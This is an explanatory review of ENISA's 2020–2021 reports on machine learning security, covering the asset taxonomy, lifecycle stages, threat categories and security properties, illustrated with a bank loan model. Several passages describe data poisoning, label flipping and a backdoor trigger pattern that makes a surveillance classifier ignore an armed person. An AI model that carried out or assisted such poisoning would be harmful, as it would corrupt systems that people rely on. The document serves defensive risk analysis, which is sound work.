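# ENISA's threat landscape and asset taxonomy for machine learning, 2020–2021

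## Who wrote the two reports, and the risk terms they use

The European Union Agency for Cybersecurity (ENISA) is the EU's expert body on protecting computer systems and networks. In December 2020 and December 2021 it published two reports on the security of artificial intelligence (AI). The first, *AI Cybersecurity Challenges*, lists the parts of an AI system that need protection and sorts the threats to them into eight categories. The second, *Securing Machine Learning Algorithms*, covers only machine learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns a task from data. It matches attacks with the weaknesses that let them succeed and proposes 37 protective measures. ENISA wrote both reports for regulators, companies, engineers and standards bodies, who could use them when assessing the risks of particular systems.

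### The agency and its advisers

The EU founded ENISA in 2004. The agency's present mandate comes from the EU's *Cybersecurity Act* (2019), a regulation that makes it a "centre of expertise" and tasks it with helping EU institutions and member states with cybersecurity policy. In January 2026 the European Commission proposed, in *The Cybersecurity Act 2* (2026), to repeal and replace that regulation.

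ENISA's two reports are advisory. According to the legal notice in both, they give the agency's own views, are for information only, and are not legal acts unless ENISA adopts them under the 2019 regulation. A company that ignores all 37 measures breaks no rule simply by doing so, but it may well break another rule, such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The GDPR makes security a principle of handling personal data, and ENISA noted in 2020 that processing such data without appropriate security measures is unlawful.

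ENISA took up AI in 2020 partly because its work programme for that year included an item on building knowledge about AI security. The other reason was the European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a policy paper published in February, which ENISA described as the forerunner of further EU initiatives and as a call for AI to be secure. The agency had touched on the subject before, in a report on autonomous agents issued under its former name. According to LexBlog, a legal commentary site, that report's concerns included malicious AI. But ENISA presented the 2020 report as its first attempt at a common baseline on threats to AI.

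The 2019 regulation allows ENISA's Executive Director to set up temporary groups of outside experts. In March 2020, ENISA's *Cybersecurity for Artificial Intelligence* (2020) invited applications for one such group and set its terms. The group would have up to 15 members and an ENISA official as chair. Its tasks were to advise on an asset taxonomy and a threat landscape, review the agency's drafts and suggest security measures. Members, but not observers, had to sign a statement that they had no conflict of interest. Up to three members could act as rapporteurs, helping with editing and document management for €450 a day. ENISA's *Call for Expression of Interest* set an application deadline of 22 April 2020, which left the group less than eight months before the first report came out.

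Six of the 15 members worked for companies: AXA, Airbus, Mastercard, Orange Polska, Post Luxembourg and the Spanish security firm S2 Grupo. Four came from national authorities, namely the German and Dutch cybersecurity agencies, the Italian data protection authority and the Bulgarian defence ministry. Three were academics, from Milan, Piraeus and Porto. The last two places went to DigitalEurope, a trade association of technology firms, and to Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, a German think tank. As observers, the 2020 report names two Commission departments, Europol, the European Defence Agency, the EU's agency for large IT systems (eu-LISA) and the telecoms standards institute ETSI. (At the group's launch ENISA had counted seven observers, not six.)

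The companies in the group buy and use machine learning in insurance, aviation, payments and telecoms. None mainly develops AI models, although DigitalEurope could represent some that do. The reports cover AI from much the same position, that of an organisation that collects data, trains or buys a model for a business purpose and then has to run it.

### How ENISA compiled the reports

Neither report names authors. Apostolos Malatras of ENISA edited both, with Georgia Dede in 2020 and with Ioannis Agrafiotis and Monika Adamczyk in 2021. Neither team ran experiments, such as attacking a model or measuring how well a defence worked.

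For the 2020 report, ENISA adapted the procedure it uses for its annual survey of cyber threats. In five steps, the analyst decides which security properties the system should have, maps its components and how they interact, identifies the assets, identifies the threats that would make those assets fail, and looks for vulnerabilities, usually by checking whether known attacks would work. ENISA carried out the first four. Listing vulnerabilities had been one of its objectives, but it explains in a footnote that this step needs specific use cases and would have to wait, and it took up the step in the 2021 report.

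The material came from desk research, meaning a review of existing publications. ENISA states in another footnote that it and the working group studied specifications, white papers and literature "without attempting any interpretation/evaluation of the assumptions". So an entry in the 2020 taxonomy shows only that some published source described the threat, and ENISA may not have checked whether it is practical.

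Review by the working group was the main safeguard against mistakes, but it was not fully independent. In the report, ENISA credits the group with feedback, insight and validation. In the press release, it adds that the group "supported the drafting", so the experts were validating a text they had helped to write. ENISA also names nine organisations whose work it used for its model of how an AI system works, and five of them had a seat in the group: the German cybersecurity agency, Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, the European Defence Agency, ETSI and the Commission's Joint Research Centre. This overlap is hard to avoid in a young field with few specialists, and it does not make the content wrong, but it makes agreement between the report and those sources weak evidence that either is right.

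ENISA used a more elaborate, three-stage method for the 2021 report. It analysed more than 200 documents, about a hundred of them on security. The team first drafted a classification of 40 common machine learning algorithms and revised it after interviews with the working group. Next it took the threats from the 2020 report, added others from the security literature, and linked each one to vulnerabilities. Finally, it looked for measures against those vulnerabilities in research papers and two general security standards, ISO 27001/2 and the American NIST 800-53, and had the working group review the result.

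The agency calls this a systematic review of the literature, but its description of the method leaves out the search terms and the rules for including or excluding documents, which such reviews normally give. An outsider therefore could not repeat the search. ENISA is more candid about the protective measures, writing that those specific to machine learning "are not validated in depth" and that researchers still need to build benchmarks for their effectiveness.

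### Asset, threat, vulnerability, control and risk

Both reports use a few terms from risk management. The 2020 report takes them from ISO 27005, an international standard on information security risk. Under that standard, risks emerge when "Threats abuse vulnerabilities of assets to generate harm for the organisation".

A bicycle left outside a railway station every working day can illustrate ENISA's risk terms. The bicycle is the asset, which ENISA defines as anything that has value to a person or an organisation and therefore needs protection. Theft is the threat, something that can exploit a weakness of the asset and so cause harm, and the thief is the threat actor. The vulnerability is the weakness itself, here a thin cable lock that bolt cutters can open in seconds. A security control is a measure that removes the vulnerability or limits the harm. It can be technical, such as a hardened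 steel lock, or organisational, such as a habit of taking the bicycle on the train. Insurance is also a control because it limits the harm, even though it doesn't prevent theft.

Risk arises when a threat, a vulnerability and an asset come together, and its size depends on the likelihood and impact of the harm. A bicycle with the same lock is at greater risk of theft in a city centre than in a village. An organisation therefore cannot work out how much risk it runs from a list of threats alone, and ENISA left likelihood and impact to later studies of particular sectors.

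Some of these terms don't fit AI neatly. "Abuse" suggests an attacker, but ENISA also counts accidents as threats, such as an employee corrupting a training dataset by mistake. The ISO phrase "harm for the organisation" is narrower still. If someone tampers with the data behind a bank's lending model and the model begins to turn down creditworthy people, the bank loses some business, but the rejected applicants bear most of the harm. In the 2020 report's pages on data protection, ENISA argues that under the GDPR the asset to protect is people's free exercise of their rights, not only the information. An organisation that applies the ISO sentence literally could leave those people out of its calculation. ENISA's own definition of an asset is safer to use because it mentions individuals as well as organisations.

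ENISA also blurs the line between a vulnerability and a missing control. Its list of vulnerabilities behind poisoning, which means corrupting training data or a model to change how the model behaves, includes "Lack of control for poisoning". That entry only points to a missing remedy. "Use of uncontrolled data", from the same list, is more useful because it shows where the attacker gets in.

### Training, models, labels and predictions

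ENISA assumed in 2020 that its readers already knew the basic terms of machine learning. Most of those terms can be explained with one example the agency used a year later, predicting the price of a house.

In its simplest form, a model for this task multiplies the floor area by a number. This number is a parameter, a value inside the model that isn't set by hand. To find it, a developer collects records of past sales. Each record has an input (the floor area) and a label (the correct answer, which here is the price the buyer paid). Suppose the parameter starts at €2,500 per square metre and the first record is a house of 100 square metres that sold for €300,000. The model's output is €250,000, which is €50,000 too low, so the training procedure raises the parameter a little. It keeps adjusting the parameter over all the records, many times, until the errors are as small as it can make them.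 This process is called training, and it produces a trained model. If the parameter ends at €3,000, the model returns €240,000 for a new house of 80 square metres. This output is called a prediction even if the house has already been sold, because in machine learning the word means the model's answer for an input, whether or not it concerns the future.

Real models can have millions of parameters or more and take photographs or sentences as input, but supervised learning, which uses labels, works the same way. ENISA's other example is a model that sorts pictures into cats and dogs. The label is the word "cat" or "dog", and the model often attaches a probability to its answer. The 2021 report calls that probability "accuracy", but the usual word is "confidence". Accuracy normally means the share of test cases a model gets right, and a model can be 95% confident and wrong. Some methods don't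 use labels and instead look for groups of similar items in the data or learn by trial and error from rewards.

ENISA does not use the word "algorithm" quite consistently. In 2020 it separated the model, which turns an input into a result, from the algorithm, which adjusts the model's parameters during training. In 2021 it often used "algorithm" for both, including in the report's title. Many of the threats in the 2021 report target the trained model rather than the training procedure, so it helps to check which of the two each threat affects.

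The example also shows why machine learning needs its own security measures. An ordinary program does what its code specifies, so someone who wants to change its behaviour usually has to change the code or find a flaw in it. A trained model's behaviour comes largely from data, so anyone who can add enough false sale prices to the records will shift its predictions without changing the code.

### Three relations between AI and security

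ENISA distinguishes three relationships between AI and cybersecurity. Cybersecurity for AI concerns the weaknesses of AI systems and how to protect them. AI to support cybersecurity means using AI for defence, for example to analyse malicious software or filter network traffic. Malicious use of AI covers its use by criminals and other attackers, and ENISA's examples include fake social media accounts and automated password cracking.

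A spam filter can fall under all three of ENISA's categories. A company that installs one is using AI for defence. If a spammer works out which words the filter overlooks, the problem is the security of AI. If the spammer then uses a text generator to write the messages, that is malicious use. The same system can move between categories because they describe situations. ENISA's definitions also overlap at one point. It counts any use of AI to subvert another AI system as malicious use, but for the victim this is also a failure of cybersecurity for AI. In this scheme, ENISA mentions generative models, which produce new text, images or other content, only as a tool for attackers, in the phrase "deep generative models to create fake data".

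The 2020 report deals mainly with cybersecurity for AI because, in ENISA's view, an organisation cannot rely on AI for its defence until the AI itself is secure. ENISA excluded the ethics of AI and GDPR compliance, and left sector-specific applications, such as those in health or cars, to later work.

ENISA concentrated on machine learning, although the definition of AI it quotes, from the EU's expert group on AI, also includes machine reasoning (planning, search and the handling of explicit knowledge) and robotics. No single lifecycle model could describe all of these in useful detail, and machine learning accounted for most of the AI in use. ENISA therefore built its AI lifecycle model around machine learning, derived its list of assets from that model, and promised to cover the other branches later.

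## Lifecycle stages and assets in the 2020 report

ENISA divides building and running a machine learning system into twelve stages. For each stage, it lists the data, people, tools and documents needed, for a total of 72 assets in six categories. Because ENISA derives the list from the stages, anything the stages omit tends to be missing from the list too. Following one dataset from beginning to end makes these gaps easier to see.

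### One set of loan records in twelve stages

A hypothetical bank wants a model to help it decide which personal loan applications to accept, and it has records of 50,000 past loans.

The first stage is business goal definition, in which the bank states what it wants the model for and turns that purpose into a question a model can answer. The bank wants to know whether an applicant will repay, so it chooses a classifier, a model that returns a class such as "repaid" or "defaulted". Predicting how much it would lose on a loan would call for a regressor, which returns a number.

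Data ingestion combines records from the bank's own database, which holds each customer's income, type of job and repayment history, with records from a credit reference agency. Each loan becomes a vector, an ordered list of values. ENISA places access control and privacy decisions at this stage, and it points out that data owners' practice of keeping data in separate compartments to protect privacy conflicts with analysts' need to join it up.

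In data exploration, staff learn what their data contains. Income is numerical, so they can calculate an average and check whether the values follow a familiar statistical distribution. Type of job is categorical, meaning that its values have no natural order. If 3,000 records lack an income, staff find out at this stage.

Data pre-processing turns the records into clean numbers. Staff correct inconsistencies, fill gaps and replace names with codes. They can convert job types to numbers with one-hot encoding, which gives each category its own position: employed becomes 1, 0, 0, self-employed 0, 1, 0 and unemployed 0, 0, 1. They also label each loan "repaid" or "defaulted". Where records are scarce, data augmentation adds modified copies, provided that the change leaves the label correct. Rotating a photograph of a dog doesn't affect its label, but changing the income in a loan record may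 make its label wrong.

The next stage, feature selection, reduces the number of columns. If the bank holds 40 values for each loan, it may keep the 12 most useful for predicting repayment. A smaller table needs less computing, can give a more accurate model and makes that model easier to explain. In model selection, the bank then picks a type of classifier and a method for training it.

Before model training, the bank splits its loan records. It might use 35,000 to adjust the model's parameters, 10,000 as a test set to measure how the model does on loans it was not trained on, and 5,000 as a validation set for model tuning. In tuning, staff choose the hyper-parameters, which are settings that training cannot learn from the data, such as how many records the algorithm processes before each parameter adjustment. ENISA acknowledges that tuning is usually part of training and says it separated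 the two to highlight the difference.

Transfer learning means taking a model that someone else has trained and training it further on one's own data. A new bank with only 2,000 loans might do this, but the bank with 50,000 does not need to.

Model deployment puts the model into use, on local devices or in the cloud, where it begins to receive new loan applications. Model maintenance then deals with changes in the world. A concept change happens when the meaning of an input or a label changes, for instance when a regulator decides that a loan counts as defaulted after 60 days without payment instead of 90. Concept drift is slower. ENISA describes the typical cause as a sensor that gradually loses precision, but for a bank it could be inflation, which raises incomes every year until the old figures become misleading.

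To keep up, the bank can retrain the model regularly on recent loans, or only when new applications become statistically different from the old ones. ENISA also recommends back testing, which compares predictions with actual outcomes, and writes that organisations know these outcomes in most cases. Lending is an exception because the bank never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. If the model wrongly rejects a whole group of people, the bank has no evidence of the mistake.

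Business understanding comes last, and here the bank judges whether the model is worth its cost. ENISA wants an estimate before deployment and a check afterwards, so part of the twelfth stage takes place before the tenth. The order is loose, and the agency allows for this by calling the lifecycle a generic model and accepting that some projects skip stages. (In its 2021 report it used a version with ten.)

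### Why ENISA derives assets from stages

By now the bank's records have changed form several times, and ENISA gives each form its own name. They begin as raw data, become pre-processed, labelled and metric (numerical) data, and end up as training, testing, validation and evaluation data. These are eight of the ten data entries in Annex A, the table that defines every asset. The other two, augmented and public data sets, apply only if the bank adds artificial records or uses data that anyone may download.

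The distinctions are useful because the records need different protection at each stage. Raw records contain names, so their theft can do a lot of harm. Once staff have replaced the names with codes, theft matters less, but an employee who changes "defaulted" to "repaid" on a few thousand loans can damage the model. After the split, someone who tampers with the 10,000 test records can make a bad model look good.

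ENISA says it starts from the lifecycle because a common model of the system helps people agree on what the parts are and how they relate, and lets an organisation assign each part an owner to receive the security measures for it. Mauri and Damiani (2022), in *Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE*, use the same six asset categories (Damiani sat on ENISA's working group). They add that attackers can manipulate training data well before the model is deployed, so a security team that examined only the finished system would look too late.

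ENISA had also planned to identify the assets' owners and the dependencies between assets. Annex A lists only each asset's category, name, definition and stage, so readers have to work out the owners and dependencies themselves.

Another drawback of the method is that the list can be no more complete than the stages. None of the twelve stages is devoted to the system's daily operation, in which the model scores one application after another, and ENISA assigns no data asset to deployment or maintenance in Annex A. Yet ENISA tells organisations, in its description of maintenance, to monitor both the data the model receives and the results. For the bank, the list therefore omits a customer's new application and its score, even though the application contains salary details and the score may decide whether the customer gets the money. The gap is wider for generative models, because users' text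 steers what the model does.

*STRIDE AI*, Khalifa University's lecture slides on Mauri and Damiani's method, includes a model's results among the assets to protect and ends the lifecycle with decommissioning. ENISA mentions disposal when it describes system lifecycles in general, but none of its twelve stages covers it. Nothing in its list would prompt the bank to ask what happens to 50,000 loan records, or to a model trained on them, when the system is retired.

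The stage column also has smaller errors. ENISA says an organisation can deploy a model in the cloud, but it assigns the cloud and the cloud provider only to ingestion, training and tuning. It assigns the process "Model selection/building, training and testing" to model selection alone, so the training stage has no processes. These errors matter mainly because not everyone will read the whole table. Annex C has diagrams that map assets to stages, and a team that deploys models will naturally look up the deployment stage.

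The approach also assumes that an organisation can see the stages. ENISA notes that vendors sell automated machine learning products that cover most of the lifecycle and are hard to inspect. A bank that buys one, for example, uploads its records and receives a model. The vendor holds the pre-processed data and hyper-parameters, and the bank may not know enough about them to name an owner.

### The six categories

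Annex A sorts the assets as follows. The counts are of its rows.

| Category | Entries | Examples from Annex A | In the loan example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 10 | Raw data, labelled data set, testing data | The 50,000 loan records |
| Models | 11 | Training algorithms, hyper-parameters, tuned model | The classifier |
| Actors | 8 | Data scientists, cloud provider, end users | The bank's analysts and loan officers |
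| Processes | 13 | Data labelling, model tuning, model maintenance | Marking loans as repaid or defaulted |
| Environment and tools | 16 | Libraries, processors, database management system | The database that holds the records |
| Artefacts | 14 | Access control lists, data governance policies, use case | The table showing which staff may open the records |
| Total | 72 | | |

Fifty-one of the 72 entries are neither data nor models. Many of them, such as operating systems and communication networks, are part of any computer system, and a competent security team would already have them on its list. ENISA included them because they support the development and deployment of AI systems. It does not define the artefacts category, but most of the entries there are things a project writes down or produces, such as requirements, charts, policies and designs.

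ENISA's reasons for placing an asset in a category are often unclear. It splits techniques for handling data across three categories, with pre-processing algorithms under models, discretisation (turning an income into a band such as "low") under processes, and the search methods for tuning under environment and tools. It classes ensembles, which combine the answers of several models, as artefacts. It also classes "high-level test cases" as artefacts, although by its own definition these consist mainly of the training, validation and test data already listed under data.

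An asset's category matters because Annex B, ENISA's table of threats, lists affected assets only by category. The entry for data poisoning lists models, processes, and environment and tools, but not data. Staff responsible for the bank's loan records who looked only under data would find many other threats, including the manipulation of labelled data, but would miss the entry for data poisoning itself.

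### Entries that overlap or do not fit

Training the bank's classifier produces a file of numbers, the weights, which match at least four entries in Annex A. ENISA defines "model parameters" as variables inside the model whose value one can estimate from data, and "training parameters" as quantities that the learning process adjusts. Both definitions describe the weights. The weights are also the substance of a "trained model" and of a "model". ENISA calls settings such as the number of records per adjustment hyper-parameters, not training parameters.

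Listing an asset twice is safer than omitting it, but duplicate entries cause problems when people act on them separately. ENISA assigns "model" to deployment and maintenance, but "trained models" only to training and transfer learning, and both kinds of parameters only to the stages in which the bank builds the model. If the bank files its weights under "trained models", the table gives it no reason to guard them after the system goes live, which is when outsiders can first use it. ENISA does not say which entry should take precedence.

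Assets are things worth protecting, but most of ENISA's description of the cloud provider concerns the dangers it brings, such as data breaches, weak authentication and insecure interfaces. A provider can be both an asset and a danger, since the bank's service stops if the provider fails, and the provider's staff may be able to read the bank's data. The bank cannot protect the provider as it protects a database. It can only choose a provider carefully, agree terms and keep a copy elsewhere. These steps protect the bank's access to computing power, which ENISA lists separately as "cloud".

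Employees can likewise be both assets and threats. The list includes the bank's data scientist as an asset, while ENISA counts insiders, whether malicious or careless, among the people who threaten AI systems. An organisation would do well to record the two roles separately because they call for different measures, such as training a second person in case the data scientist becomes unavailable and restricting the data scientist's access to limit the harm they could do.

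ENISA lists "model performance" as an asset, but it is a property: the accuracy and speed with which a model turns inputs into answers. It is valuable, perhaps more so to the bank than anything else in the table, but nobody can lock it up or back it up. The bank protects performance by protecting the records, the weights and the computers, so it would make more sense to treat a fall in performance as a sign that one of those is damaged. Mauri and Damiani take roughly this approach. They include correct output in their definition of availability, one of the security properties that an asset can lose.

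ENISA uses "end users" in two senses in the report. The lifecycle chapter includes consumers and the general public, but Annex A limits the term to people inside an organisation who use and benefit from the system. The bank's loan officers fit both definitions. An applicant fits neither very well, since they don't operate the model and may not benefit from it. The neighbouring entry, "service consumers / model users", covers people who rely on models or use them through a service, which again suggests the loan officer.

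Past borrowers are missing too. An ENISA footnote says that for personal data, "data owner" is equivalent to the data controller, the organisation that decides how to use the data. So no actor entry clearly covers either the people whose records train the model or the people it judges, and a bank working only from Annex A would protect its loan officers and cloud contract before considering its customers. This omission is hard to reconcile with ENISA's argument, earlier in the same report, that under data protection law the asset is the free exercise of people's rights.

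### The assumption that data sources are secure

ENISA writes in a footnote to the lifecycle chapter that "the data sources for AI have been protected and are considered to be secure". This is a large assumption, because ENISA assigns more assets to data ingestion than to any other stage, 22 of the 72, compared with 19 each for training and tuning.

The assumption is also hard to reconcile with some forms of poisoning. It can hold when a bank employee swaps labels during pre-processing, because the source may have been sound. But ENISA's Annex B also includes the threat that data brokers and providers manipulate the data they send, deliberately or by accident. The credit reference agency that supplies the bank is both a provider of this kind and a data source.

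Perhaps ENISA only meant to limit the report to data from ingestion onwards and leave the security of the credit agency's own computers to others. Its treatment of sensors supports this reading, since ENISA says it has not fully explored threats to the devices that feed data into AI systems and refers readers to its other publications. But this reading does not explain the entry on brokers, and the footnote applies to the whole document. Another footnote makes the assumption harder to defend. In it, ENISA sorts data by origin and lists Twitter, YouTube and Facebook, where almost anyone can post, alongside official registers.

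*Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019), which ENISA lists among the works behind its lifecycle model, starts from the opposite premise. Written as guidance for security reviews at Microsoft, it tells engineers to assume that an attacker has compromised both the training data and its provider. In one example, a company trains its models on oil futures data from a well-known and trusted website. An attacker breaks into the site's database and can alter the figures at will, and nothing in the training process reveals it.

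The two documents may differ partly because they have different purposes. ENISA was writing a general overview and had to limit its scope. Marshall and colleagues were writing questions for people about to release a product, and the bank needs those questions. Marshall and colleagues ask how an organisation would know that someone had tampered with its data, whether its supplier has a way to report a break-in, and whether the organisation could go back to an earlier version of the model. A bank that relied on ENISA's footnote would see no reason to ask its credit agency about any of this.

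Training data can be vulnerable even when its source is secure, as a case from Mauri and Damiani shows. They examined a system that predicts hardware failures for a solar energy company. Devices at the power stations sign the readings they send, so the company can detect forged ones. But the company adds the labels afterwards, on its own platform, before the training data goes to a separate machine learning platform. The signatures don't cover the labels, so an attacker with access could still flip them. Working stage by stage helps an analyst find this weakness because it directs attention past the well-protected source to the stage where the labels are added.

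### An unfinished list and the supply chain

ENISA does not present its asset list as complete. It calls asset mapping an ongoing task that will take time to mature, given the number of techniques, the variety of settings in which organisations use them, and neighbouring fields such as robotics and facial recognition. It adds that the scale and complexity of the supply chain make the task harder, and it leaves these difficulties to future work.

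On the supply chain, the report refers to *Understanding the Security Implications of the Machine-Learning Supply Chain* (2020) by Herpig, who was a member of ENISA's working group. Herpig defines the chain as the data, tools, services, software and hardware needed to develop a model. It begins when somebody generates or acquires the data, one step before ENISA's data ingestion, so it includes the sources that ENISA assumed to be secure. In his example, a user uploads a photograph to a social media profile, and a third party later scrapes it to train a facial recognition system. Whoever first stored the picture had no reason to protect it as training data, because it wasn't training data yet. ENISA's lifecycle starts with one organisation's business goal, so it doesn't cover that period.

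ENISA's reply is reasonable about missing entries. Mauri and Damiani also regard identifying assets as a continuing task that must keep pace with the technology. The reply is less convincing about the duplicates and conflicting definitions, because an editor could have settled in 2020 whether end users include the public and whether training parameters differ from model parameters.

ENISA acknowledged in its *Multilayer Framework for Good Cybersecurity Practices for AI* (2023) that its 2020 and 2021 studies gave incomplete guidance on the machine learning lifecycle. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Content Assessment*, a summary of the 2023 report, the two studies do not cover the entire AI lifecycle or its associated infrastructure.

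## Threat categories and security properties in the 2020 report

Listing the assets is the third of five steps in ENISA's method for threat modelling, which means working out in advance what could go wrong with a system. The fourth step led to Annex B, where ENISA sorts the threats into eight categories and marks the security properties that each one may damage.

### The five steps

The hypothetical bank starts with the objective that nobody can alter a loan record unnoticed (objectives identification). It then traces the records back to the credit reference agency (survey) and identifies the labels "repaid" and "defaulted" as assets to protect (asset identification). Staff note that an employee could switch labels (threat identification), so they check who can edit them and whether the database records each change (vulnerability identification).

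ENISA identified threats to each asset by looking for failure modes, the ways an asset can stop doing its job. It doesn't show this analysis, but Mauri and Damiani, who follow the same five steps, do. They ask how each asset could fail and how somebody could misuse it. For example, developers can use validation data to decide when to stop training. If someone alters even one record, the model's error may seem to rise and training may end too early. Annex B of ENISA's report has a matching entry, "Compromising ML training – validation data".

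Mauri and Damiani also show what the fifth step, which ENISA postponed, would add. For the solar energy company, they drew a threat tree, a diagram that splits a threat into the different ways an attacker could carry it out. The tree divided tampering with the training data into injecting false records and switching the labels on real ones. The devices' signatures allowed Mauri and Damiani to rule out injection but not label switching. Annex B gives readers no such basis for ruling out threats.

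### Seven kinds of threat actor

ENISA names seven kinds of people and organisations that may harm AI systems. Cybercriminals want money, and might break into a chatbot to steal card details or hold an AI-based warehouse system to ransom. Company insiders may steal or sabotage a dataset, or damage it by accident. States and the groups they sponsor search for weaknesses in other countries' AI systems to do harm or gather intelligence. Terrorists might use hacked driverless cars as weapons. Hacktivists, who mostly have ideological motives, might attack an AI system for publicity. Script kiddies run attack programs written by others because they lack the skill to write their own. Competitors may attack a rival to gain market share.

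The agency warns that the list does not rank these actors by how likely they are to attack. The list also doesn't connect them to particular threats. Of the seven, only insiders appear by name in Annex B. The people who cause harm there more often come from the asset list: data owners who hide data to protect business secrets, cloud providers who replace one model with another, and end users who misunderstand what a model can do. Some of them could count as insiders, since ENISA includes contractors with access to an organisation's networks, but a data broker that sells bad data and an AI agent that causes harm itself fit none of the seven very well.

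If the bank worried mainly about competitors, it would have to go through Annex B and judge for itself which threats a competitor would have the ability and motive to carry out.

### The eight categories and the number of threats

The categories come from the agency's general threat taxonomy, which is older than its work on AI. *ENISA Threat Taxonomy* (Marinos, 2016) is an initial version, based on material that ENISA had used internally between 2012 and 2015 to organise information about threats to information and communication technology. The entries in the table below are rows of Annex B.

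| Category | Meaning | Entries | AI example from Annex B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nefarious activity and abuse | Malicious acts meant to steal, alter or destroy a target | 39 | An attacker hides a trigger pattern in training data |
| Eavesdropping, interception and hijacking | Listening to, interrupting or taking over other people's communication without consent | 5 | A thief intercepts data during ingestion |
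| Physical attacks | Destroying, altering, stealing or gaining unauthorised access to hardware and other physical assets | 5 | An attacker damages the hardware that hosts a machine learning platform |
| Unintentional damage | Harm, or a loss of usefulness, that nobody intended | 19 | The training data does not represent the people the model will judge |
| Failures or malfunctions | An asset works only partly or not at all | 15 | The system has too little storage or computing power |
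| Outages | An unexpected break in service, or a drop below the required quality | 2 | A network outage delays the system's decisions |
| Disasters | A sudden accident or natural catastrophe that causes great damage or loss of life | 2 | A flood destroys the hardware that runs the model |
| Legal | Action by third parties to prohibit something or obtain compensation under the law | 9 | A data supplier does not comply with data protection rules |
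| Total | | 96 | |

ENISA's entry on the trigger pattern is much more specific than most. In its example, an attacker adds an image to the training data of a classifier connected to a surveillance camera. The image contains a certain pattern of pixels and is labeled "policeman". Once the system is in use, the attacker walks past the camera holding a gun and wearing a T-shirt with that pattern, and no alarm goes off.

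ENISA states that Annex B describes 74 threats, but the table has 96 rows with 72 different names. The agency doesn't explain the gap between 74 and 72. Fifty-one names appear once, 18 appear in two categories and three appear in three. Those three are "Label manipulation or weak labelling", "Compromise of model frameworks" (the software and hardware for training and running a model) and "Corruption of data indexes" (the structures that make a dataset quick to search).

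Twenty-one threat names recur. ENISA explains that a threat can be, for example, both an accident and a malicious act. This accounts for the ten names that appear under both unintentional damage and nefarious activity. The corruption of data indexes also appears under legal threats, which is harder to explain, since the description there covers system crashes and denial-of-service attacks but mentions no law. Few of the nine legal entries describe legal action. One of them is vendor lock-in (dependence on a single supplier), which ENISA concedes is not necessarily a cybersecurity threat.

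The categories are also uneven in size. Outages and disasters together have four entries, all of which would apply to any computer system. Nefarious activity has 39, listed in roughly alphabetical order without subheadings. This imbalance probably arose because ENISA applied a general scheme to a field with many attacks of its own. Annex D maps the threats to lifecycle stages, so readers can look up the attacks on a particular part of their system.

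### Three security properties and ten derived from them

For each threat, ENISA marks whether it may affect confidentiality, integrity or availability, the three standard properties in computer security. A bank's loan records, for example, are confidential if only authorised people can read them. They have integrity if they are correct and nobody has altered them without permission. They are available if staff and systems can use them when needed.

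ENISA does not define confidentiality, integrity or availability, and it uses availability in an unusually broad sense. In one entry, an attacker adds random records to a training set until no model trained on it can give a meaningful answer. ENISA classes this as a threat to availability, although the model still runs and responds. If availability includes being useful, corrupted data will often damage both integrity and availability. ENISA marks these two properties without confidentiality in 32 rows, more than any other combination.

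The agency then gives rules for working out the effect on ten further properties. Three are traditional security properties, and seven come from the EU's expert group on AI, which had drawn up a checklist for trustworthy AI.

| Property | Plain meaning | Loss that may affect it, according to ENISA | Is a loss of integrity enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | Data and results are genuine | Integrity | Yes |
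| Authorisation | Only people with permission can act | Confidentiality and integrity | No |
| Non-repudiation | Nobody can deny what they did | Integrity | Yes |
| Robustness | The system copes with disturbances | Availability and integrity | No |
| Trustworthiness | People can rely on the system | Integrity, confidentiality and availability | No |
| Safety | The system does not endanger people | Integrity or availability | Yes |
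| Transparency | The operator can disclose how and why the system behaved as it did | Any of the three | Yes |
| Explainability | People can work out the reasons for an output | Any of the three | Yes |
| Accountability | An organisation can trace actions to those responsible | Integrity | Yes |
| Personal data protection | People keep their rights over data about them | Any of the three | Yes |

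These rules do little to distinguish threats, because all ten rules include integrity. The last column applies "and" strictly, so authorisation, for example, is at risk only if both confidentiality and integrity suffer. On that reading, a loss of integrity alone may still affect seven of the ten properties. If "and" is read as "or", it may affect all ten. ENISA marks integrity in 60 of the 96 rows of Annex B, so each of those rows puts at least seven properties at risk.

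Threats to availability are just as hard to separate. Twenty rows list availability alone, among them floods, distributed denial-of-service attacks (which overwhelm a system with traffic) and vendor lock-in. Under the rules, all twenty may affect the same four properties: safety, transparency, explainability and personal data protection. The bank can't explain a loan decision while a flood keeps its servers offline, but the rules don't help it decide which threats to explainability deserve its attention. They also leave out a more basic problem, a model too complex for the bank's staff to understand, because this can happen without any security failure.

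Some of ENISA's reasoning is also doubtful. The agency argues that a breach of confidentiality, integrity or availability can reduce transparency by hindering the disclosure of why and how a system behaved as it did. This makes sense when records are lost or altered, but it is hard to follow for confidentiality, since outsiders would know more about the bank's model if a thief published it.

ENISA mentions Microsoft's STRIDE as one of the most prominent threat modelling methods. *Cyber Risk Propagation and Optimal Selection of Cybersecurity Controls* explains that each of STRIDE's six threat types violates exactly one security property. Tampering violates integrity, for example, and information disclosure violates confidentiality. An analyst who knows which property matters for an asset can therefore narrow down the threats to consider. Mauri and Damiani apply this method to machine learning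 with six properties in total, and they choose different ones for different assets. Labelled training data needs integrity and authenticity, whereas a trained model needs integrity and availability.

ENISA was writing for policymakers as well as engineers, and it may also have intended its rules to show them that weak security can undermine the aims of trustworthy AI. The rule on personal data protection does this best because the agency gives an example of each kind of loss. Combining several datasets may reveal personal data to people who should not see it. Poor or biased data may lead a system to classify people wrongly and exclude them from a service. If an AI-based service fails, people may lose access to their own data.

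### One threat in three categories

The annexes list "label manipulation or weak labelling" under nefarious activity, unintentional damage and failures. For the bank, this threat means that some loans are labelled "repaid" when the borrower defaulted, or the reverse.

In all three places, ENISA lists the affected assets as data and processes. These two categories contain 23 of the 72 assets, many of which have nothing to do with labels. Annex A is more precise about the stages, assigning the labelled dataset and the work of labelling to pre-processing, and training data to model selection, model training and transfer learning. So the error enters during pre-processing and does harm in training, when the bank fits the model to wrong labels. The bank may notice when it tests the model, but if the test records contain the same errors, it may not find out until borrowers start to default.

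Of the three entries, ENISA marks the malicious version as a threat to integrity and availability, the accidental one to availability only, and the failure to confidentiality and integrity. Under the strict reading of ENISA's rules, a dishonest employee therefore threatens eight of the ten derived properties, and a careless one threatens four.

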